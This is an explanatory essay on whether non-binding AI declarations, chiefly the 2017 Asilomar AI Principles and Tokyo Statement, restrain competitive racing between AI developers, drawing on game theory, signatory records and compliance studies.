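# Non-binding AI agreements and declarations, and whether they restrain racing

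## What these declarations are and how to tell whether they restrain a race

Non-binding AI declarations are public statements of aims or promises by researchers, companies or governments about how they will develop artificial intelligence. No court or regulator can enforce them. Signatories have issued many since 2017, including lists of principles, company pledges to the White House and statements from government summits. Several express concern that developers competing to be first will neglect safety. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes one of the Asilomar AI Principles, that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards".

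Suppose two developers, A and B, have signed that sentence. They are building similar systems, each wants to release first, and each has a safety test that would take another two months. The question is whether signing leads either developer to run the test when it would otherwise have skipped it. Seeing both run the test would not show that signing had this effect, since both might have run it anyway.

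### What counts as a non-binding declaration

Whether a document between states is a declaration or a treaty depends on what the participants intended, not on the document's title. In 2026 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, provisionally adopted a definition of non-binding agreements, which Santalova (2026) reproduces in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. It covers written agreements among states and international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that a clause denying legal force is normally enough to show this intention, though other clauses may contradict it. The committee deliberately left out private entities, so the definition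 excludes a company's pledge to a government, even though such a pledge raises much the same problem.

Institut de Droit International (1983) held that mere declarations of intent have no legal effect unless they produce an estoppel, which roughly means that others relied on the statement and those who made it can no longer go back on it.

A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it once it takes effect. A law binds everyone under its jurisdiction, including those who never agreed to it, and a contract binds its parties, any of whom can sue to enforce it. A company sets its own internal policies and can rewrite them alone. The internal policies that matter most here are safety frameworks, in which a company says which risks it tests for and what it will do if they pass set limits. Once a company publishes such a policy as a promise to outsiders, the policy works much like a declaration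 with a single signatory.

Whether an AI agreement is legally binding is a separate question from whether it restrains racing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but that it was not yet binding on anyone in March 2026. Even if it enters into force, it will impose no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models, the kind that the leading developers compete to build.

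Nearly everything else is soft law, meaning norms without legal force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a count of more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI. Governments like soft law because it is flexible. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) found that many states urged the Commission to avoid making such agreements more rigid.

### Why a race tempts developers to cut corners

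A race is a contest in which developers or states gain from being first and so are tempted to spend less time on safety. Corner-cutting means skipping or shortening safety work to move faster than a rival.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe how competition can lead developers to cut safety testing. Testing uses money, staff and time that a developer could put into speed. The first company to market may win users who find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce hardware, data and talent. If developer A cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and developer B's gets worse, which gives B a reason to cut too. If both do, they end up in roughly the same positions as if both had been careful, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also profit from speed, yet this spiral is rarer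 among them. Askell and her co-authors attribute the difference to regulation, liability and market pressure, which keep safety from falling below a tolerable level.

Their argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they concede that AI may not offer one, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also use "cooperate" narrowly, to mean that each developer keeps its safety work at an acceptable level. Developers can still compete over everything else.

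Experimental evidence on the temptation is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants in a game of repeated choices. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. They predicted fewer unsafe moves under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found no difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their rival had just made one, and players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The result is suggestive at most, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and none of the participants ran a laboratory. Still,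 if people respond to their rival more than to the danger, a believable promise from the rival might change what they do.

### When talk can change behaviour

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses small games with numbered payoffs to examine when such statements should matter. Two of these games apply to developers A and B if the moves are renamed. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

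In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by cutting corners and 7 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 6 by doing the same and 5 by being careful. Either way, A gains one point by cutting corners, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and get 6 each, when they could have had 7 each by both being careful.

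Suppose A promises to be careful. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such a promise. It is self-committing if A has a reason to keep it once B believes it. It is self-signalling if A would want B to believe it only when it is true. A's promise fails the first test because A gains from breaking it, and the second because A wants B to be careful whether or not A keeps the promise. Even if B believed A, B would still gain by cutting corners, so a declaration should change nothing in this game.

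In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here A's best move depends on what A expects of B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 9*p* to A on average, and cutting corners is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Being careful is therefore better for A only if *p* is above 7/8. At 80% confidence A cuts corners (7.8 against 7.2), and at 95% A is careful (8.55 against 7.95). A declaration that raised each side's confidence from 80% to 95% would lead both developers to be careful instead of cutting corners, without any penalties.

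It is disputed whether a declaration alone could raise confidence that far. The promise is now self-committing, since A wants to keep it if B believes it. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that it is still not self-signalling. Even if A secretly plans to cut corners, it would rather have B be careful, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Honest and dishonest developers would therefore sign the same text, so B learns nothing from the signature. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

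Experiments tend to show that communication helps people cooperate, with exceptions. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than the other features it tested. The effect of communication is hard to reconcile with the theory, which gives talk no role in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin suggest that, at moderate stakes, many people play the prisoner's dilemma as if it were an assurance game, because they want to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. However, *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports that cooperation fell in an experiment where strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could publicly commit themselves. Companies with a market at stake may also not behave like volunteers playing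 for small sums.

A more dependable remedy is to change the payoffs with a sanction, a penalty for breaking a promise. In the prisoner's dilemma table, any sanction above one point makes careful work the better choice for a signatory. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the sanction has to exceed two points. This is why verification, a way for outsiders to check that a promise is being kept, is important. A promise backed by sanctions and verification is no longer cheap talk, whatever its legal status. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a chance of detection in its multi-step model of an AI race.

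Papers disagree about which of the two games describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, maps races over capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma picture to people who favour racing, and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm a rival's military, are in an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. If winning that race brings a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system or of a domestic seizure of power, then a reckless victory is worth less than mutual restraint. In the tables, victory is worth 8 in both games, while mutual restraint is worth 7 in the prisoner's dilemma and 9 in the stag hunt.

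The answer therefore depends on how dangerous each developer believes its own corner-cutting to be, and two rivals can disagree about that. If A fears a catastrophe and B does not, A is in an assurance game with an opponent who always does better by cutting corners, and no reassurance from B should persuade A. Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if everyone defects, little to lose from being careful alone, and little to gain from exploiting a careful rival. A bare declaration can act directly only on trust, because the other four are facts about the payoffs.

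### How a text without legal force could still matter

A declaration could restrain a race by creating shared expectations, as the assurance game describes. Developers who have all signed the same statement know what the others regard as acceptable, and each knows that the others know. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Conn interviewed about the Asilomar principle, thought that a cooperative research culture had to come first.

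Declarations can also restrain companies through their reputations. A company that publicly breaks its word may lose customers or invite regulation, and a signed text makes the breach easier to point out. This works only if someone notices the breach, and Askell and her co-authors warn that buyers of AI systems usually cannot judge how safe those systems are.

Staff can often tell whether a company has kept its promise, or at least whether a test took place. An engineer who objects to skipping a test is in a stronger position if the chief executive has signed a promise to run it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on pacing AI development from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, the developers of the most capable models. The statement is evidence that staff will act together on their concerns, but not that they have held an employer to an earlier promise.

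A declaration can also give outsiders a standard for judging the companies that sign it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53%. The White House had set up no monitoring, but outsiders could do some of it because the wording was public.

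Finally, soft law can serve as a draft for binding law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that it can build norms and momentum towards treaties, and AI already has a small but clear precedent. The definition of an AI system in the Council of Europe's binding convention comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose AI principles are non-binding.

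Public commitments may also have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues caution that a commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the company has acted have less reason to act themselves.

### Three questions for every case

1. Did the signatories promise anything about speed or competition?
2. Did they comply?
3. Is there evidence of a counterfactual effect?

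The first question rules out many commitments as evidence of restraint. A company can keep a promise to label AI-generated images while racing as hard as ever, so even perfect compliance with that promise would not show that it had slowed down.

Compliance means doing what the text says, whatever the reason. Judging it requires some form of verification and wording precise enough to tell when someone has violated it. For example, the White House commitments included "empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had done that.

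A declaration's counterfactual effect is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without signing. This is different from compliance, because a developer may keep every promise by doing only what it would have done anyway, or miss its target and still be more careful than if it had not signed.

This third question is the hardest, first because there is no control group. Companies aren't assigned at random to sign, as patients in a medical trial are assigned to treatment, and nobody can observe how a company that signed would have acted that year if it hadn't. Declarations also tend to appear when public concern is high, which is when companies have other reasons to change course.

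Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not solve the problem, because companies choose whether to sign, and those most willing may have the least to change. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to join the White House commitments scored an average of 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had joined more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

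Many promises also describe what signatories already do. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues observe that the market clearly rewards such reporting anyway. Several companies earned full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

Indirect evidence can still narrow the range of answers. A practice is stronger evidence of restraint if it began soon after signing rather than years before, and if it required the signatory to give something up. The strongest evidence would be a developer that held back a finished model while a rival released one, and recorded internally that it did so because of the promise. Failure is easier to establish because it requires no control group. If a signatory plainly does what it promised not to do, the promise did not restrain it on that occasion.

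## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. They came out of a January 2017 conference at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer technology away from large-scale risks, held the 2017 conference. The sentence that developers A and B signed in the example above is principle 5, the only one that deals directly with competition between developers. Four others also relate to racing.

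### The conference and the drafting

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January, after a workshop for researchers the institute had funded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists sessions on jobs, human-level AI, superintelligence and law. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who also helped pay for the event.

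Sources differ on how many people attended. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts attendance at over 1,000. The institute's own list has 157 entries, covering 141 people in a group photograph, one of them unidentified, and 16 who missed it. The list has at least one gap, because Hassabis is on the programme but not among the names. Attendance was probably still close to 160, and the higher figure is almost certainly a mistake.

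In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute describes how the organisers and guests produced the text:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and boiled the list down to a set of principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the guests, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the list heavily.
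4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, improved others and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the guests on every version. They kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who was there, described a less orderly process in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on his site Slate Star Codex. He thought most of the proposals were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI. The guests discussed them over lunch, table by table. A Harvard philosophy professor led Alexander's table to what seemed, in hindsight, the obvious answers. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became deeply invested, and his girlfriend said that some tables "did everything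 short of come to blows". Conference policy discouraged guests from reporting who said what, and Alexander did not say which sentences they had argued over.

Participants also discussed racing. Alexander recalls a worry that two teams close to superintelligence would both skip safety testing. The participants thought this called for domestic regulation and international cooperation. But most of them were American or European, and they realised they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia, although Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu was there. A promise to cooperate can only reassure developers about the rivals who make it, and many possible rivals did not attend.

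### Why a 90% threshold favours general wording

If all 157 people on the list voted, a wording needed 142 votes to pass, rather than the 79 required for a majority, so 16 objectors could block it. The programme lists at least 18 of the 157 as affiliated with companies developing AI, including Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Those 18 could have blocked a wording on their own if they all opposed it, but there is no evidence that they voted as a group.

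The threshold also works against detail when nobody is organising opposition. Suppose everyone supports a vague version of principle 5, and someone proposes adding a deadline, a named inspector and a duty to publish test results. If each addition puts off a different 5% of voters, a version with any one of them would pass with 95%, but a version with all three would get 85% and fail. The institute's account gives no examples of wordings that failed, so we cannot tell how often this happened.

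Principle 19, which survived this process, states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Two computer scientists who signed the principles interpreted this very differently in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. Dan Weld agreed with the sentence but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Roman Yampolskiy thought researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

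The text is supposed to reassure rivals about each other. But if A and B can read the same sentence differently, B can learn very little from A's signature about whether A will spend two months on a safety test.

Near-unanimity does have value, because everyone learns that almost everyone else has agreed. Alexander credited the conference with creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on giving AI systems the right goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

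### The five principles that bear on racing

The institute published the final text as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). None of the five principles in the table has a deadline.

| Principle | Content | Who must act | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Research culture | Foster cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers | Not stated | Not stated; secrecy might count |
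| 5. Race avoidance | Cooperate actively to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards | Teams developing AI systems | Evidence from inside a team that it skipped safety work |
| 18. AI arms race | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Not stated; in practice, states | Competing military programmes, with no threshold given |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Apply strict safety and control measures to AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself | Not stated | Weak measures, with no definition of "strict" |
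| 23. Common good | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Not stated; in practice, its developers | Evidence of a developer's real purpose |

Principle 4 concerns research culture. A laboratory that stopped publishing its methods would be less transparent, but the principle does not specify what a laboratory should disclose or to whom.

Principle 5 is the clearest about who must act, but it is much less clear about what teams must do, because it refers to "safety standards" and AI developers had few in common. Seven months after the conference, Conn was still asking how research teams around the world could be encouraged to develop such standards together. The word "cooperate" is also a problem, because developers who each test thoroughly on their own avoid cutting corners without cooperating, while developers could also cooperate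 by agreeing to shorten their tests.

Principle 18 concerns weapons rather than commercial AI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed, told the Future of Life Institute that militaries were already in an arms race over autonomous weapons. If he was right, the world was already failing to live up to the principle when it appeared, and no signatory was clearly at fault. Fortune (2018) reported that in July 2018 more than 2,400 people pledged never to help design lethal autonomous weapons. This pledge dealt with the problem better because it covered the signer's own work, so an employer or colleague could notice if someone broke it.

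Principle 22 has the strongest wording and is one of only three to use "must", where most of the others use "should". It requires strict precautions for AI systems that recursively self-improve, meaning that a system makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. A developer far ahead in this could pull away from its rivals, so developers would be strongly tempted to hurry. But principle 22 neither forbids such systems nor slows their development, and a company can build one and call its own precautions strict.

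Principle 23 limits the purpose of building superintelligence but not the pace. It is compatible with racing, since a developer can argue that it must win to stop a less public-spirited rival from keeping the benefits. The philosopher Patrick Lin foresaw part of this problem in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), where he expected people to disagree about whose ethics to follow, each claiming that their own were best.

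### Who would police principle 5?

Conn asked several academics about principle 5 in 2017, and their answers were mostly sceptical. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, strongly supported the principle but thought it would be "quite difficult to police that, except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". She added that a great deal would depend on who else was in the field. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and companies with a stake in secrecy.

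Lin wanted a cooperative culture to come first, but he told Conn that one would be hard to build. Lawyers, doctors and architects need training and a licence, so their professions can set a code of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI, whether at Google or in a basement. Lin still signed the principles and thought norms were much better than nothing, but he expected trouble if they were "our primary line of defense".

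Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, saw cutting corners on safety as selfish. He told Conn that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only for someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits while the public bears the risk. If so, sharing the gains from AI widely, as principles 14 and 15 recommend, would discourage racing more than any appeal to cooperate.

Musk described a different motive, fear. In a remark that Conn quotes, he said companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor who is racing "will crush you". This fits the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game equally well, since being careful alone is the worst outcome in both. The remark does not cover what a company would do if it trusted its rivals to be careful.

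John Havens of the engineering association IEEE was more hopeful. He argued that time spent on safety standards leads to better products and more trust. If customers reward safe products, companies have less reason to cut corners. This only works if customers can tell which products are safe, and Askell and her co-authors doubted that they usually can.

The most practical proposal for enforcing the principles came from Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety who refused to sign them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017), he pointed out that principles 7 and 8 call for transparency only about the causes of harm and about decisions in court, so the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the other principles. He cited Volkswagen, which had used secret software to cheat on emissions tests. He proposed that developers disclose what their advanced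 systems are for and how they work, and that governments look for hidden projects by their heavy use of processors, network capacity and electricity.

That would have been a form of verification, which principle 5 lacks. Hibbard also complained that principle 18 covers only weapons, although AI races in business and politics could do great harm too. He expected many people to object that transparency would take away their competitive advantage. At Asilomar, 16 such people would have been enough to keep it out of the principles.

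### Which company heads signed, and what they did next

In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the institute lists Hassabis, Musk, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple among the signatories. It also claims the support of research leaders at OpenAI and Facebook but does not name them there. GeekWire had reported the signatures of Hassabis and Musk when the principles came out. At the time, Hassabis ran DeepMind, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had co-founded OpenAI. Altman and Amodei attended the conference, but that does not establish that they signed.

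Principle 5 is addressed to "teams", but the signatories were individuals, whom the institute counted as researchers and other endorsers. Hassabis could sign without committing DeepMind to anything, and no company had to change a budget or a release date.

The public record on weapons is consistent with the Asilomar principles. Fortune lists Musk and DeepMind's co-founders among the signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge. Their signatures show what they intended, but not that any of them turned down a contract.

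It is hard to find any sign that the principles restrained racing. By 2023 OpenAI and Google were offering rival chatbots, ChatGPT and Bard. In a letter that March, the institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Hassabis and Altman did not sign it, although both signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction two months later (Fortune, 2023). Musk signed the letter, but by July he had his own AI company, xAI, which he presented as a bid to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023).

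None of this clearly breaks principle 5, because a person can found a company, compete hard and still test carefully. Musk's stated purpose for xAI is also the kind that principle 23 allows. But his conduct is closer to his 2017 remark, that companies have to race when their competitors do, than to any promise to hold back.

Blue and Hogan also cite Google's firing of two of its AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, as evidence that well-meaning principles fail to change what companies do. The dismissals fit poorly with the culture of "trust, and transparency" that principle 4 calls for. But the principle is so general that Google's managers could have sincerely endorsed it that same week, and the case has no direct connection to the speed of AI development.

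### An invited group writing its own rules

Blue and Hogan object to the process as well as the results. They argue that it let people with a financial interest in AI define the problem, while everyone else could only receive the finished text. The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only". This objection is serious for a rule about racing because several of the people who voted on principle 5 worked for the companies that would have to slow down. Blue and Hogan quote a warning from Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 meeting, that self-governance by scientists comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

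They also find the wording vague and at times confused. For example, Principle 1 contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, although something undirected can do good and something well controlled can do harm. They also do not accept that cooperation is always healthy, because open conflict between companies and policymakers is a normal part of making policy.

Their objection to who wrote the rules still holds, but some of their case is weaker. They name Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, among those conspicuously absent from the conference, but she is on the institute's list of attendees. Kate Crawford, whose work they cite on AI's environmental impact, is on the list too. They also say the event focused on speculative dangers to future generations and neglected harms AI was already doing. The programme had an afternoon on superintelligence, but it also had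 one on jobs and a morning on law and ethics, and principles 8, 12 and 13 deal with courts, personal data and liberty.

The organisers reply that they never meant the principles to be a finished code. Conn called them "the beginning of a conversation" and quoted Walsh's description of them as a work in progress. The institute published interviews about individual principles, including doubts such as Weld's. Lin told Conn that he had signed because the list consolidated earlier ones from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House, and that he expected clarifying it to take work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also welcomed the principles as part of a "global conversation", according to the centre.

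This is a fair defence of using general wording in January 2017, but it is less convincing for the years that followed, because the institute never issued a more precise version. The wording of the 23 principles was unchanged when a California legislator put them before the state assembly in June 2023.

### What became of the text

Signatures grew quickly at first, from more than 800 when GeekWire covered the launch to over 1,500 by the time of CSER's statement and more than 3,800 in August 2018. The 2023 California resolution, which AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces, gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, or 5,720 in all. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still showed 5,720, compared with 31,810 for its pause letter. Either people stopped signing or the institute stopped counting, and in both cases the total doesn't measure support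 during the years when competition between AI companies was fiercest.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 through ACR 215, which only expressed support for them as guiding values. The measure had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly in June and the Senate in August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute called it "legislation" and a historic step, and its policy lead, Jessica Cussins, said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The institute conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

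A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, followed in 2023. It requires only that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the author. The Assembly's privacy committee noted in its analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), that the principles were not legally binding, and it recorded no registered support or opposition. AI companies evidently saw no reason to oppose the resolution. The committee also listed two bills from the same session that would have had practical effects, one to create a state office for AI and one to regulate automated decision tools. Both had stalled in committees that examine costs. The resolution, which cost nothing, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0.

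The resolution seems to have gone no further. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows the Senate referring it to a committee that August, with no later action. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but this is probably an error, because the two-year legislative session ended that day and unfinished measures lapsed.

In its 2023 pause letter, the institute that had coordinated the principles called them "widely-endorsed" and quoted principle 20, which calls for planning and managing advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. Blue and Hogan recount that the letter then complained that this level of planning was not happening and warned of a "dangerous race". The principles had at least given the institute a standard for criticising AI developers six years later, although companies faced no penalty for falling short of it.

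*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats Asilomar principle 7, that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. It adds that they should also be able to find out who is responsible, which most of the 2017 text does not specify.

In April 2026 a separate conference at Asilomar led to seven new principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat adopted them, drawing on discussions among more than 100 experts (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*). All seven headings contain the word "must". Under one principle, developers of frontier models should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make it easier to build or use weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.

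This is more specific than principle 5 because it sets out who must act and when. The narrower subject may explain some of the difference. The procedure may too, since a secretariat that adopts a text itself does not need 90% of attendees to agree. But Berke and colleagues do not ask developers to publish their assessments, so outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a company in a hurry had skipped one.

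## The Tokyo Statement of 2017

The Tokyo Statement, titled "Cooperation for Beneficial AI", is a text of about 200 words calling for worldwide cooperation to make AI safe and useful. Participants in a one-day meeting in Tokyo endorsed it in October 2017, nine months after Asilomar. It has no numbered principles and assigns no tasks. Such a text could restrain a race only by changing how people think and talk about racing, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

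### The meeting

Four organisations ran the meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, on 12 October 2017: the University of Tokyo's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, the Tokyo startup Araya, and two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The organisers explain on the University of Tokyo's event page, *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, that most groups working on safe and beneficial AI were Western, mainly from English-speaking countries, and that other voices needed to join them. Participants at Asilomar had noticed the same gap when they realised how few AI researchers they knew in China and Russia.

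Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, reported on the meeting and the public symposium before it in a set of slides, *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*. He wrote that foreign groups were already settling guidelines for AI at gatherings like Asilomar, and that Japan needed to connect its own work with theirs.

Kanai counted 90 participants. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) puts the number at around 100, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. The morning had two panels, one of non-profit and academic groups and one of companies. The company panel included speakers from Google's Hong Kong office, Microsoft Japan, the online retailer Rakuten and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large American technology companies had founded. In the afternoon the participants split up to discuss 13 themes, including whether AI needs regulation and how to avoid an arms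 race between global powers.

The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, so nobody could report who had said what. Kanai explained that this let people speak freely, apart from their official positions. That is good for discussion, but it weakens an endorsement, because a manager at Microsoft Japan who endorsed the text as an individual would not have committed Microsoft to anything.

The programme lists nobody from OpenAI or from a Chinese company. The participants with links to China were Bing Song, of the Berggruen Institute's China centre, and Danit Gal, of Peking University. The group was wider than at Asilomar, but few of the speakers could have decided when a leading laboratory would release a model.

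Much less is known about how the statement was written than about how the Asilomar principles were. The university reports that the participants endorsed it but does not describe any drafting or vote. CSER still called it "forthcoming" on 7 November, so the final version probably appeared some weeks after the meeting. Anyone could then sign through an online form and add a comment. The university's page links to a list of signatories, but the list itself is hard to find, so it is unclear how many people signed and whether any of them ran an AI company.

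### What the text asks for

The University of Tokyo's *Tokyo Statement* has four short paragraphs. It begins with the idea that AI will soon affect the whole world no matter where it is developed, so making it beneficial is a challenge for everyone. The signatories then urge that "these challenges be addressed in a spirit of cooperation, not competition". They want AI to be "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust" and to fit the values of the communities where it will be used. They also call for civil society, industry, academia and policymakers to collaborate, and for every culture and nation to have a voice.

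It is unclear how much competition this rules out. "These challenges" are the challenges of making AI beneficial, so rivals could compete over products as long as they cooperated on safety. Askell and her co-authors use "cooperate" in a similarly narrow sense. But the next paragraph calls for wide collaboration on "the development and deployment of AI", which would include products. A company could sign with the narrow meaning in mind while its critics expected the broad one.

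The text also never specifies who should do any of this. Suppose developers A and B both sign, and A then skips its two-month safety test. B could object that A's system is not demonstrably safe, but A could answer that the statement contains no instruction for developers to test anything. Asilomar principle 5 is also vague, but it names development teams and safety standards, so B could point to a team that had cut corners on safety. Almost any conduct is compatible with the Tokyo text, so nobody can measure compliance with it.

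"Demonstrably" is the most promising word in the statement, because a system is demonstrably safe only if someone can show others evidence that it is. Another sentence specifying who must show what to whom would have been a start on verification.

Some of the people involved were aware that compromise can weaken an agreement. The next day, the AI company GoodAI held a workshop on AI races at Araya's office. Eight of its 14 participants had been on the programme or the organising committee of Beneficial AI Tokyo. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the discussion for GoodAI, record a concern that if everyone compromises too much, the result "could be too diluted to make an impact". They were writing about consensus in general, but the Tokyo Statement is a fair example of this dilution.

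### How talk of a race could cause one

There is still a case for such a text. Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director, had helped organise the Tokyo meeting, and Stephen Cave, CFI's director, had spoken at the symposium before it. About a month later they finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which argues that describing AI development as a race between countries or companies can be dangerous, as can an actual race. The dangers it considers include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. The paper also looks for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The Tokyo Statement offers one by presenting AI as a potential achievement of the whole human species.

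The assurance game shows how the story could come true. Suppose A is 95% confident that B will be careful, so A is careful too. Politicians and executives in A's country then spend a year insisting that B will do anything to win. If A's confidence falls to 80%, A does better by cutting corners, even though B's behavior has not changed. B notices, loses confidence in A and cuts corners too, so the people who warned of a race can claim they were right. The talk would not have this effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cutting corners whatever it expects the other to do.

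Race talk may even be more believable than a promise. Aumann's objection to promises was that A wants B to be careful whatever A itself intends. For the same reason, A has nothing to gain from alarming B, so if A announces that it will win at any cost, B may well conclude that A means it. B should be less sure if A was really seeking money or lighter regulation from its own government, but B may not be able to tell. It would therefore be hard to cancel out an alarming statement with a reassuring one.

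Mistaken beliefs about a race have a precedent in the late 1950s, when American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead of them in long-range missiles. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts this "missile gap", which did not exist, from a memoir by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg. As a remedy, it recommends vigorous intelligence-gathering and a sober reading of the results. That would give A evidence about B, which a general appeal for cooperation cannot provide.

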